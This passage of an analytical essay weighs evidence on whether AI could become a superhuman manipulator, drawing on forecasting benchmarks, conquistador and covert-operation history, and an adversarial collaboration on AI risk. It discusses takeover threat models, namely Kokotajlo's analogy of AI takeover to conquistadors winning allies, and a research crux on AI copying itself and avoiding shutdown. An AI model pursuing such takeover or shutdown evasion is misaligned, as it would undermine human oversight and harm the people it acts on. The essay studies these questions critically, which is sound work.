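The other major comparison is ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", taken from betting and forecasting sites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap in scores as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

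Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern one-off events, while looking up a lot of figures helps with dataset questions. The institute described its results as more consistent with AI and superforecasters being level than with an AI lead.

### A human score from 2024

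The superforecasters on ForecastBench have not competed since 2024, and the institute itself warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*, a reply published later in July. It added that the superforecasters had barely updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although experiments show that they do better in teams.

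*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, shows that the old scores come from one set of questions that 39 superforecasters answered in July 2024. On the 57 market questions in that set that have since resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market prices' was 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220, but on different and more recent questions.

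Comparing those two margins makes sense only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. The comparison understates the AI's skill relative to the superforecasters' if markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade on them, and overstates it if newcomers betting for fun have made markets less accurate. New human forecasts on current questions would avoid the problem. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but seems to have published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment fears that another one-off round would also go out of date, and wants a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their answers.

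This objection does not apply to the Metaculus results, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus also let its professionals exchange views, so they were more like the human teams that Narayanan and Kapoor described. In July, Good Judgment pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had won every round "by a large margin", but the two reports since then show no such margin.

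### Forecasts that come with an answer attached

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. A system could score well by repeating that price, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The same objection applies to the human forecasters, who also saw the prices. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

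The important question is whether anyone improved on the price. ForecastBench converts its scores into an index on which always answering 50% earns about 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Dominus worked out what a forecaster would earn for simply copying the price, as of August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
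| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The basic models' forecasts contained almost no useful information without the price, and were less accurate than the price itself when the models had it. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

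Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had named them before the analysis began. On that test both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The lenient test is fair for the superforecasters, since nobody selected them for their scores on these questions. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, and the best of several hundred entries usually looks better than it is, so the test is less appropriate for Cassi.

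The Financial Times tested an AI system on the interest-rate decisions of the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market and by its own account relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters did better than both. In September 2025, for example, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so a forecast of 92% earned a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100%. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible. A few such successes are weak evidence of better judgement, especially when reported by a company that sells forecasts.

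### Questions about the next few months

Nearly all of these contests concern the near future. The questions in Metaculus's spring round had answers within about five months. Good Judgment considers this short time frame a serious limitation, and it is one for testing the claim that nobody can foresee the state of a country in ten years. The Fragile Families teams had to predict six years ahead and did far worse than forecasters who predict a few weeks ahead, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

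An agent that can keep adjusting its plans may need accurate forecasts only for the next few months, so a short forecasting horizon limits it less than it limits someone who will have only one chance to act.

The averages can also hide subjects on which everyone forecasts badly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that every year the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. This fits Popper's argument that discoveries are especially hard to foresee, but chance alone should produce surprises in both directions. If forecasters are wrong in the same direction year after year, some of their error is bias that a better forecaster could remove. Humans and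 AIs can therefore be equally accurate on a subject while both are well short of the best possible accuracy.

### What a tie means

The bots now roughly match professional forecasters. Both sides should have expected this at some point, because improving AI forecasters would reach the human level whether they then stopped there or surpassed it. Only a lasting plateau or a clear AI lead would distinguish the two cases.

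The two latest Metaculus rounds are too imprecise to show that the bots are starting to plateau, even though the bots gained less than a point between them. The bots gained about 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and at that pace they would have reached about +7 in the summer. Their average pace measured from 2024 was much slower and would have brought them only to about +1. The summer interval of about −7 to +6 counts slightly against the faster trend, but it fits the slower trend and a plateau equally well.

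A small lead would also be hard to detect. Given how much scores varied between questions in the spring round, Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions to have a good chance of detecting a true lead of two points. That round had 99. Even after several more ties, either AI or humans could still have a small lead.

Irreducible error is only one possible cause of a long plateau. An AI that relies heavily on market prices will stay near the accuracy of the people who set those prices, however predictable the events are. Human forecasters are also improving with AI's help. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so humans might keep pace with the bots by using them. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to test AIs without access to human forecasts against people without access to AI. It would also help to track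 whether both groups are becoming more accurate on questions of similar difficulty, because if they are, a tie between them doesn't mean that accuracy has reached a ceiling.

The bots seem to have room to improve. De Neufville points out that they still can't read some web pages that humans can, sometimes misapply the rules of probability and can be overconfident. Fixing these faults should reduce avoidable error. He thinks AI's great advantage is the amount of research it can do. In half an hour a bot can complete work that would take him a week, and one read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents to answer a single question. As with the persuasive chatbots, the advantage would come from doing a lot of ordinary work quickly. If bots beat human forecasters by reading more, the two sides will still have to agree whether a win through better information counts against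 Narayanan and Kapoor.

Some people say AI already has a clear lead. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that, at a conference in June 2026, the founder of one forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. If many such systems kept winning against markets full of skilled humans, that would be strong evidence that forecasting ability can exceed the human level. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it, and a trading bot can also make money by reacting faster than people do. A record of every bet by every such company would be much more informative than reports of the biggest successes.

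### Forecasting an event and causing it

An AI could win all of these contests without being able to make anything happen, just as people can predict the tides but not change them. Steering events does depend partly on forecasting, but of a different kind. Someone who wants to bring down a government needs to know what would happen if she leaked a document or funded a strike, not just how likely the government is to fall anyway. Alexander distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which give the probability of one event if another happens. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on conditional questions, and the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that the AIs had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

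Even a correct conditional forecast may not be enough to decide what to do. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might be more likely in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. This could be because an already weak economy turned voters against the Republicans, in which case electing Democrats would not have caused the bad economy. A planner needs to know what her action would cause, and election results don't directly show that because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won.

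An AI might get closer by making a conditional forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to work through, but an AI could do it with enough computing power. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

The institute is trying to measure causal forecasting with a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused. Nobody can run this experiment on a real country. A game has fixed rules and far fewer variables than a society, so a good score would not show that an AI could predict the effects of a real policy. But the test could show whether the AIs that now match superforecasters on ordinary questions are nearly as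 good at predicting the consequences of an action, which is the skill a manipulator would need.

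## What historical cases can show

Unlike the experiments, history includes people who tried to take control of whole societies while others fought to stop them. A few succeeded, but what their success shows depends on how many others tried and failed.

### Ten successes out of how many

Suppose a historian writes a book about ten adventurers, each of whom seized a country with a few hundred followers. The book would read the same in both of these invented worlds:

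| | World with 12 attempts | World with 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 | 10 |
| Failures | 2 | 490 |
| Success rate | 83% | 2% |
| Best guess about the next attempt | It will probably succeed | It will almost certainly fail |

The ten may have been the ablest of the 500, so a low success rate doesn't show that they were merely lucky. But their victories alone don't show that they were skilled, either. If 1,000 generals each fought five battles and a coin toss decided every battle, about 31 would win all five, and their admirers could still credit those wins to skill.

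Knowing the result also changes how people see the events before it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and told another group nothing about the ending. People who were told an ending tended to think it had been more likely from the start than people who were told nothing did. A risky plan that succeeds therefore tends to look sounder in hindsight than it was.

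### Mexico and Peru

Kokotajlo wrote his essay on the conquistadors partly to answer people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, instead described conquest as a diplomatic process that can start small. A newcomer defeats one rival, or wins one over without a fight, and that rival's soldiers help against the next. He also did not think the conquistadors' equipment was overwhelming. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many conquistadors swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

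Events in Mexico fit this description fairly well. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and allied with Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Mexica, who dominated the Aztec empire. He took the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner in the capital, Tenochtitlan. In the summer of 1520 its people drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. According to World History Encyclopedia, Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, received reinforcements by sea and took the city of Texcoco, which became his base for besieging the capital. Meanwhile, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months, as Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs* recounts. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521.

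Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, just as Atahualpa was winning a war for the throne against his half-brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting and captured him.

Historians increasingly reject the question of how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. Dyck (2024) calls it misleading in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the claim that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire a "blatant falsehood". Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk says native allies made up 98% of Cortés's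 army.

Kokotajlo can accept all this, because winning allies is central to his account. But who was using whom remains in dispute. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because in many cases local leaders forged the alliances with the Spaniards rather than the other way around. In one of the books under review, Stefan Rinke argues that the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because he was useful for their own political goals. The same events could be described as a small state enlisting well-armed foreigners to destroy its old enemy. If that version is right, some of the cunning that Kokotajlo credits to Cortés belonged to the Tlaxcalans.

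Historians also disagree about Cortés. Restall considers him "a mediocre captain" and incredibly lucky, according to HistoryNet's review of a later Restall book. Fernando Cervantes gives him more credit in Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders*. Cervantes thinks the Mexica could have finished off the Spaniards during the retreat from Tenochtitlan, and most Spaniards would have gone home after such a defeat. But Cortés had noticed that the city depended on imported food, and he returned to starve it.

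The hostility between Tlaxcala and the Mexica, the resentment of the Mexica empire's subjects, and the Inca war of succession all existed before the conquerors arrived. The conquerors deliberately captured the Mexica and Inca rulers and cut off Tenochtitlan's food, though the siege also depended on their allies. Smallpox is harder to classify, because the Spaniards brought it to Mexico without planning to. Many historians think it had also killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the war of succession. If so, Europeans helped cause that war before Pizarro arrived to exploit it.

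The war in Mexico, which Restall considers partly Cortés's own doing, comes closest to engineered luck. Cortés helped turn an old hostility that he had not created into a war that destroyed an empire. He used force as well as diplomacy, so his success is better evidence about social steering than about what anyone can achieve by talking.

Kokotajlo's best argument against luck is that there were three such conquerors, from neighbouring countries, within a few decades. The third, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, where European diseases gave him no advantage. Three cases suggest that the Spanish and Portuguese had some advantage over the people they attacked. They are weaker evidence that the commanders were unusually skilful, because good ships and steel would have helped a mediocre captain too.

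How much a conqueror won is also a poor measure of skill. One reader of the talk compared conquerors to billionaires, who are not a million times cleverer or more hard-working than other people. Someone with a modest advantage can keep gaining until nothing is left to win, so their total depends mainly on how much was available.

Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to conclude from them, with probabilities, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. Few writers take this precaution against hindsight. He gave himself, for example, a 20% chance of ranking Cortés's most important technologies in the order steel armour, horses, steel weapons and guns. But he was predicting his own later opinions, so he also decided whether his predictions came true.

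### The expeditions that failed

When someone asked Kokotajlo about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. In *The Luna Expedition*, Worth (2017) counts at least 11 Spanish expeditions that reached southeastern North America alone before 1559. Not all of them aimed at conquest (a missionary led one), but five of the leaders had died in the attempt, and Spain still had no foothold there.

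That year Tristán de Luna tried again with 1,500 people, including some 200 Aztec warriors and craftsmen. His party was about three times as large as the one Cortés had landed with. Five weeks after he reached Pensacola Bay, a hurricane destroyed seven of his ships and nearly all his food. The survivors held on for two years before Spain gave up the colony. The hurricane was bad luck, but a more careful commander might have unloaded the food by then.

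How successful the conquistadors look depends on which expeditions we count. Kokotajlo points out that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. The Spaniards did extremely well if we count only attacks on large empires, but badly if we count every armed party that hoped to find another Mexico. The Post Hole's *Myths of the Spanish Conquest* says that Cortés and Pizarro were no different from other conquistadors and "simply happened to be the ones who bumped into the most powerful empires". An empire may even have been easier to take over than scattered villages, because the Spaniards could capture its ruler and keep using its system of tribute.

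A few men took part in both successful and failed expeditions, which helps separate their skill from their circumstances. Hernando de Soto grew rich as one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, then died leading his own expedition through southeastern North America. Pedro de Alvarado fought under Cortés in Mexico and later invaded Guatemala. In 1534 he set out for the northern Inca lands, but after a disastrous crossing of the snowy Andes, he found that a rival had already founded a Spanish city at Quito. Pizarro made two failed expeditions to Peru before the successful one, according to History Hit's *Who Were the Conquistadors?*.

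De Soto and Alvarado presumably didn't lose their abilities between expeditions, so their changing fortunes are some evidence that circumstances mattered a great deal. Pizarro's case is less clear, because when he returned he had royal permission and knew the coast better, and he also found Peru at war. A few careers can't settle the question, but comparing the same person's results in different places is more informative than another biography of Cortés.

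### Sixty-four covert operations

Government archives from the Cold War allow a more complete count of attempts. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, used declassified documents to list American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, and found 64 covert attempts and six open ones. Her list includes 45 more covert attempts than the largest earlier study, so a success rate calculated from that study would have left out most of the cases.

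An attempt counted as a success if US-backed forces came to power during the operation. By this definition, 25 of the 64 covert attempts (39%) and four of the six open attempts succeeded.

The definition of success doesn't require the United States to have caused the result. A success rate doesn't measure influence, because it doesn't account for how likely the result was anyway. Covert support for a side in an election had the highest success rate, at 75%, but in France, Italy and Japan, the parties that the United States supported already had a steady lead in the polls. O'Rourke warns that the importance of American actions is most in doubt in the kinds of operation with the highest success rates.

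Nine of the 13 American-backed coups succeeded, or 69%, compared with a base rate of 48% for all coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, according to a separate study by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. If American backing made no difference, there would still be about a 10% chance of nine or more successes out of 13. The comparison is also imperfect because American officials could choose which plotters to support and may have preferred likely winners.

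Results depended heavily on the target. Covert attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time against American allies, 42.9% of the time against nonaligned countries and 10.3% of the time against Soviet allies. The same government carried out all these operations, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain most of the gap. American-backed forces faced Soviet security forces in Soviet-allied countries, and the Soviet Union was nearly always covertly helping the other side in nonaligned ones. The success rates are what one would expect if influence falls as opposition grows, although the targets also differed in other ways, such as how democratic they were.

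Someone who believes in superhuman manipulation can rightly reply that human officials of broadly similar ability ran all these operations, so the figures can't show what a much more capable agent would have achieved against a Soviet ally. The data can show that circumstances matter, but skill varied too little for them to rule out that it matters too.

Putting someone in office was also only a means to an end. O'Rourke compared the targeted countries with similar countries where the United States had not intervened, and found that successful operations did not improve relations with the new governments. The new leaders faced the same domestic pressures as the old ones, and about half of them later lost power violently. If success meant a friendly government ten years later, the success rate would presumably be lower than 39%.

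In an average ten-year period, the United States had about a 5% chance of a military dispute with a given country, but the chance was 50% after a failed covert attempt. Some of that difference probably existed beforehand, because governments on bad terms with the United States were more likely to become targets. But a difference remained after O'Rourke matched the targets with similar countries.

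A list of this kind omits operations that nobody has discovered, and these may include the most skilful manipulation. But successes that nobody knows about can't be evidence for the manipulation claim.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Hindsight can also make an ineffective influence campaign look effective. People may assume that Russia's effort to help Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential election worked because he won.

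Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested part of this assumption in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the election. They also collected the posts of every account these users followed and identified those from the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. They estimated that 32 million Americans might have seen at least one of these posts.

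Most people would have seen very few of these posts, as 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to favour Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, perceptions of polarisation or votes.

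The result has a margin of error, however. In the main comparison, exposure went with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. A rise of 0.78 points sounds large enough to matter, because Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if Twitter users voted as often as everyone else, the effect on the whole electorate would be about:

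> 0.21 × 0.78 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

Hillary Clinton would have needed to win Wisconsin and two other close states to change the outcome. These posts therefore probably did not decide the election, although a national survey could miss a larger effect in a particular state.

Eady and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only Twitter and measures which posts could have appeared in people's feeds, not which ones they read. They add that the relationship might not be causal, because nobody assigned the posts at random, and that the study doesn't measure the effects of hacking and leaking information about politicians.

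Researchers suggest that the largest effect of Russia's influence campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. The campaign may have done rather well if Russia mainly wanted to damage trust in elections, but its activity on Twitter apparently did little to win votes for Trump, if that was the main goal. Someone who chooses the goal after seeing the results can therefore call the campaign a success or a failure.

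### Minimums and maximums

A human success sets a minimum for what is possible. Cortés began with a few hundred Spaniards and, with local allies, overthrew the Aztec empire. A superintelligence with the same means and opportunities could presumably do at least as well. But human failures don't show that a more capable agent would also fail. People failed to fly for centuries, even though flight was possible.

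A historical success sets a minimum for what persuasion can achieve, but only in similar circumstances. Cortés's victory shows that someone could recruit Tlaxcala against an existing enemy, but not that anyone could have persuaded it to attack a trusted friend.

Failures are still evidence, but how much we can learn from them depends on their causes. If Luna lost his food through carelessness, a more careful agent in his position might have succeeded. But the parties that found no empire to capture would not have found one by being cleverer, and better judgement would mostly have led them not to go.

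### Testing skill against circumstances

The most informative question about these cases is how much success depended on the manipulator's skill and how much on circumstances. The two views predict different patterns, as in this table of invented success rates:

| | Favourable circumstances | Unfavourable circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent | 40% | 5% |
| Very able agent, if skill can overcome circumstances | 80% | 60% |
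| Very able agent, if circumstances dominate | 50% | 6% |

An able agent does better than an average one on either view. The clearest disagreement is about what happens when circumstances are bad, and books about great conquerors seldom cover those cases. To find out, researchers would have to choose and code the cases by rules like these:

- Take the cases from a list that someone made before anyone knew the results, such as the licences that the Spanish crown issued to would-be conquerors.
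- Judge success by the goal and deadline that the agent stated at the start.
- Rate the agent's skill only from earlier achievements. Otherwise Cortés counts as skilful because he won, and his victory then counts as evidence that skill wins.
- Have different people rate the circumstances, using only information from before the attempt and without knowing how it ended.
- Publish the rules, and the result that would count against each view, before comparing the ratings with the outcomes.

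Any historian would recognise the conquest of Mexico even with the names removed from the description, so obscure cases would be more useful. Surviving documents may also credit the wrong person. Pedro de Alvarado is known as the conqueror of Guatemala, but Dyck notes that his brother Jorge brought more of it under Spanish control.

The researchers would also need many cases. If able agents succeeded 50% of the time and average ones 30%, the researchers would need about 90 attempts by each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There were probably too few conquistadors for that, but there have been hundreds of coup attempts and thousands of election campaigns. Campaign managers would be especially useful to study because many work on one election after another, in both safe and hopeless seats.

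Historical cases would count against claims of superhuman manipulation if able agents did hardly better than average ones in unfavourable circumstances, or if people who had succeeded once did no better the next time than comparable beginners. They would support such claims if the same few people kept achieving goals they had announced beforehand, in places that independent raters had judged stable and well defended. If each attempt had only a 10% chance of success, a person named in advance would succeed three times in a row by luck one time in a thousand.

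Neither result would transfer directly to a superintelligence. If the whole human range of intelligence is tiny, as Yudkowsky argues, skill might make little visible difference among people but an enormous difference above the human range. Believers in superhuman manipulation who would use this argument to dismiss an unfavorable result should make it before the study begins. They would then have to be equally cautious about citing Cortés or Lenin as evidence of what superior cunning can do.

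## Tests that either side could fail

Few people on either side of this dispute have said in advance what would change their minds, but some have made predictions that could fail. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) quotes this in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* as a sign of how seriously the industry takes the danger. Altman's prediction would fail if AI became generally superhuman while persuading no better than people, but he did not say how to measure either ability.

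Ren and Khoja's *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025) made a more specific prediction, giving a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026, AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans who work without AI at forecasting geopolitical events. Either beating superforecasters or getting a lower Brier score than a respected forecasting site on a representative set of questions would count as a success. Ren and Khoja were betting against Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They took its prediction to mean that AI would not reach this level for at least a decade.

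Written criteria narrow arguments about who was right, but they don't always end them. The deadline has passed in this case, and people could still argue either side. The bots have only tied with Metaculus's professionals. Cassi AI's system scored better than market prices on ForecastBench, but it had seen those prices. But bots that tie with some of the world's best forecasters presumably beat "most trained humans", which is what the question asked about.

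### Alexander's two-year test

In July 2026, Scott Alexander proposed testing Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view, including their prediction about persuasion, by seeing whether AI forecasters level off near the best humans or keep improving. He generally disagrees with them, but wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and had not found a decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

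His figures show how far apart the two outcomes would be. On a Metaculus rating scale, he estimated that the best AI systems stood at about 31 and top professionals at 36, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continued, the AI rating would be:

> July 2027: 31 + 12 × 0.9 ≈ 42

> July 2028: 31 + 24 × 0.9 ≈ 53

A plateau at the top human level would leave AI near 36 instead. Two years should be long enough to tell 36 from 53, even with noisy scores. But AI might also stop at 42, above the best humans but well below the trend. In his proposal, Alexander doesn't say which side that result would favour.

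It is too early to tell which outcome will occur. By November, Alexander thought AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Wilson found that the bots' small gain between the spring and summer rounds could easily have been luck (p = 0.784).

Alexander also showed how hard it is to accept an unwelcome result. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, since people who work on AI have sometimes predicted its progress better than superforecasters have. But he admitted that he had rejected the forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview". Before seeing any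 more of their answers, he could list the kinds of question on which he expects AI forecasters to do badly, which would turn his excuse into a testable prediction.

### Whether forecasting can stand in for persuasion

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that forecasting is a poor test case. Its writer once helped compare prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models, using American football, baseball and box office revenue. The markets were only slightly more accurate. A game between two top teams is close to a coin toss, and no amount of research makes it much more predictable. If most forecasting questions are similar, AI could stop slightly above the human level in forecasting and still become vastly better than people at most other things. Candy Land, a children's board game, involves no skill, so we couldn't judge a machine's abilities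 by its failure to beat people at it.

A plateau in AI forecasting would be weak evidence about persuasion, because the randomness that limits forecasters need not limit persuaders. Continued gains would be stronger evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor based their predictions about both forecasting and persuasion on the view that humans are already near the limit. If that view proved wrong about forecasting, we would have less reason to believe it about persuasion.

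AI's skills at persuasion and forecasting already seem to be developing at different rates. In 2026, AI led champion debaters by about four points in text conversations but only matched professional forecasters. Kokotajlo's mixed record on AI suggests that skill may not even transfer between kinds of forecasting. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that methods that work for forecasting technical progress often can't be applied to political change, or give the wrong answer when they are.

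Tadepalli would use persuasion as a test case for other skills that are hard to grade, such as AI research. Researchers can compare an AI's persuasiveness in experiments with its influence outside them, and Tadepalli thinks the persuasiveness has not carried over so far. AGI Friday also tentatively accepts persuasion as a fair test. Both sides have made claims about persuasion, so testing it directly makes more sense than inferring it from forecasting scores.

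### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The most thorough search for evidence that would change people's minds was an *adversarial collaboration* on AI risk in general. In this kind of project, opponents work together and try to agree beforehand on what evidence should change each of their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises the work, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the details.

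The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned researchers whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) above 10%. For eight weeks in 2023, both groups read, debated online and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their estimates of the risk.

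The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, then asked everyone how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator of dangerous AI abilities, such as METR, would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's disagreement by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

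But a question with a small average effect can still have one answer that matters a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not:

> 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The event would cut this person's estimate by three-quarters, but they don't expect it to happen. Good tests of the manipulation claim should therefore involve results that one side thinks unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if a single question were expected to settle a large disagreement, the two groups would probably already disagree less.

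More discouragingly, the groups wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AIs seeking power. The sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many steps. A similar split over manipulation would leave sceptics waiting for a demonstration that believers thought unnecessary.

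The Forecasting Research Institute seems not to have published a second round by early December 2026. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for some questions from the 2022 tournament that led to the collaboration. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while experts had given it 24.6%. Across participants, however, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts on these benchmarks give little reason to trust their greater worry about the long term. Most of the other short- and medium-term questions will not have answers until 2030.

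Events seem to change people's minds more readily than arguments do. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the collaboration, and three of them credited policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI risk. Events also changed Robert de Neufville's view of AI forecasting. In 2025 he doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August 2026 they were solving important open problems in mathematics, so he gave up that objection.

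De Neufville also came to think that judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI has time to do one. He works with Preseen, whose bot came third in a Metaculus tournament that spring, so he knows such bots well but also has a reason to favour them. Still, one reason for his earlier doubts was specific enough to be shown wrong, and he changed his mind when it was. He now thinks only that AI is close to the best humans at forecasting, which doesn't tell us whether it will surpass them or become better at manipulation.

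### From present systems to a superintelligence

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so applying any result to one requires an assumption about how persuasive power grows with ability. Researchers can check part of that assumption by giving the same test to several generations of models.

In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, making a model ten times larger added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. If that trend continued, making a model a million times larger would add about 10 points. That would be a large gain in political persuasion but nowhere near control, so anyone who expects much more has to explain what would produce it.

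Better training is one candidate. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient a learner an AI would have to be to extract useful social knowledge from them. Researchers could test whether models that learn from such conversations persuade better. If they do, the models might only have become better at arguing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that people easily confuse persuasion with manipulation, and that a rising trend in one doesn't guarantee a rising trend in the other.

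A trend can also rise steeply just before it levels off. Suppose we rate persuaders on a scale like the one for chess players and add a ceiling:

> success rate = c / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

Here *R* is the persuader's rating, *D* is how hard the targets are to persuade, and *c* is the share of targets a perfect persuader could win over in the time allowed. If the strongest form of the manipulation claim is true, *c* is 1. This table compares two invented cases. In the first, *c* is 1, so there is no ceiling, and *D* is 800. In the second, *c* is 0.3 and *D* is 590.

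| Persuader's rating | Success with no ceiling | Success with a 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| 800 | 50% | 23% |
| 1,200 | 91% | 29% |

For the two weakest persuaders, the cases look almost identical, and researchers would need tens of thousands of conversations to tell 3.1% from 2.9%. A rise from 1% to 3% would fit a believer's expectation that the rate will climb to 100% and a sceptic's expectation that it will stop at 30% equally well. Researchers could find the ceiling only by testing much stronger persuaders or much easier targets.

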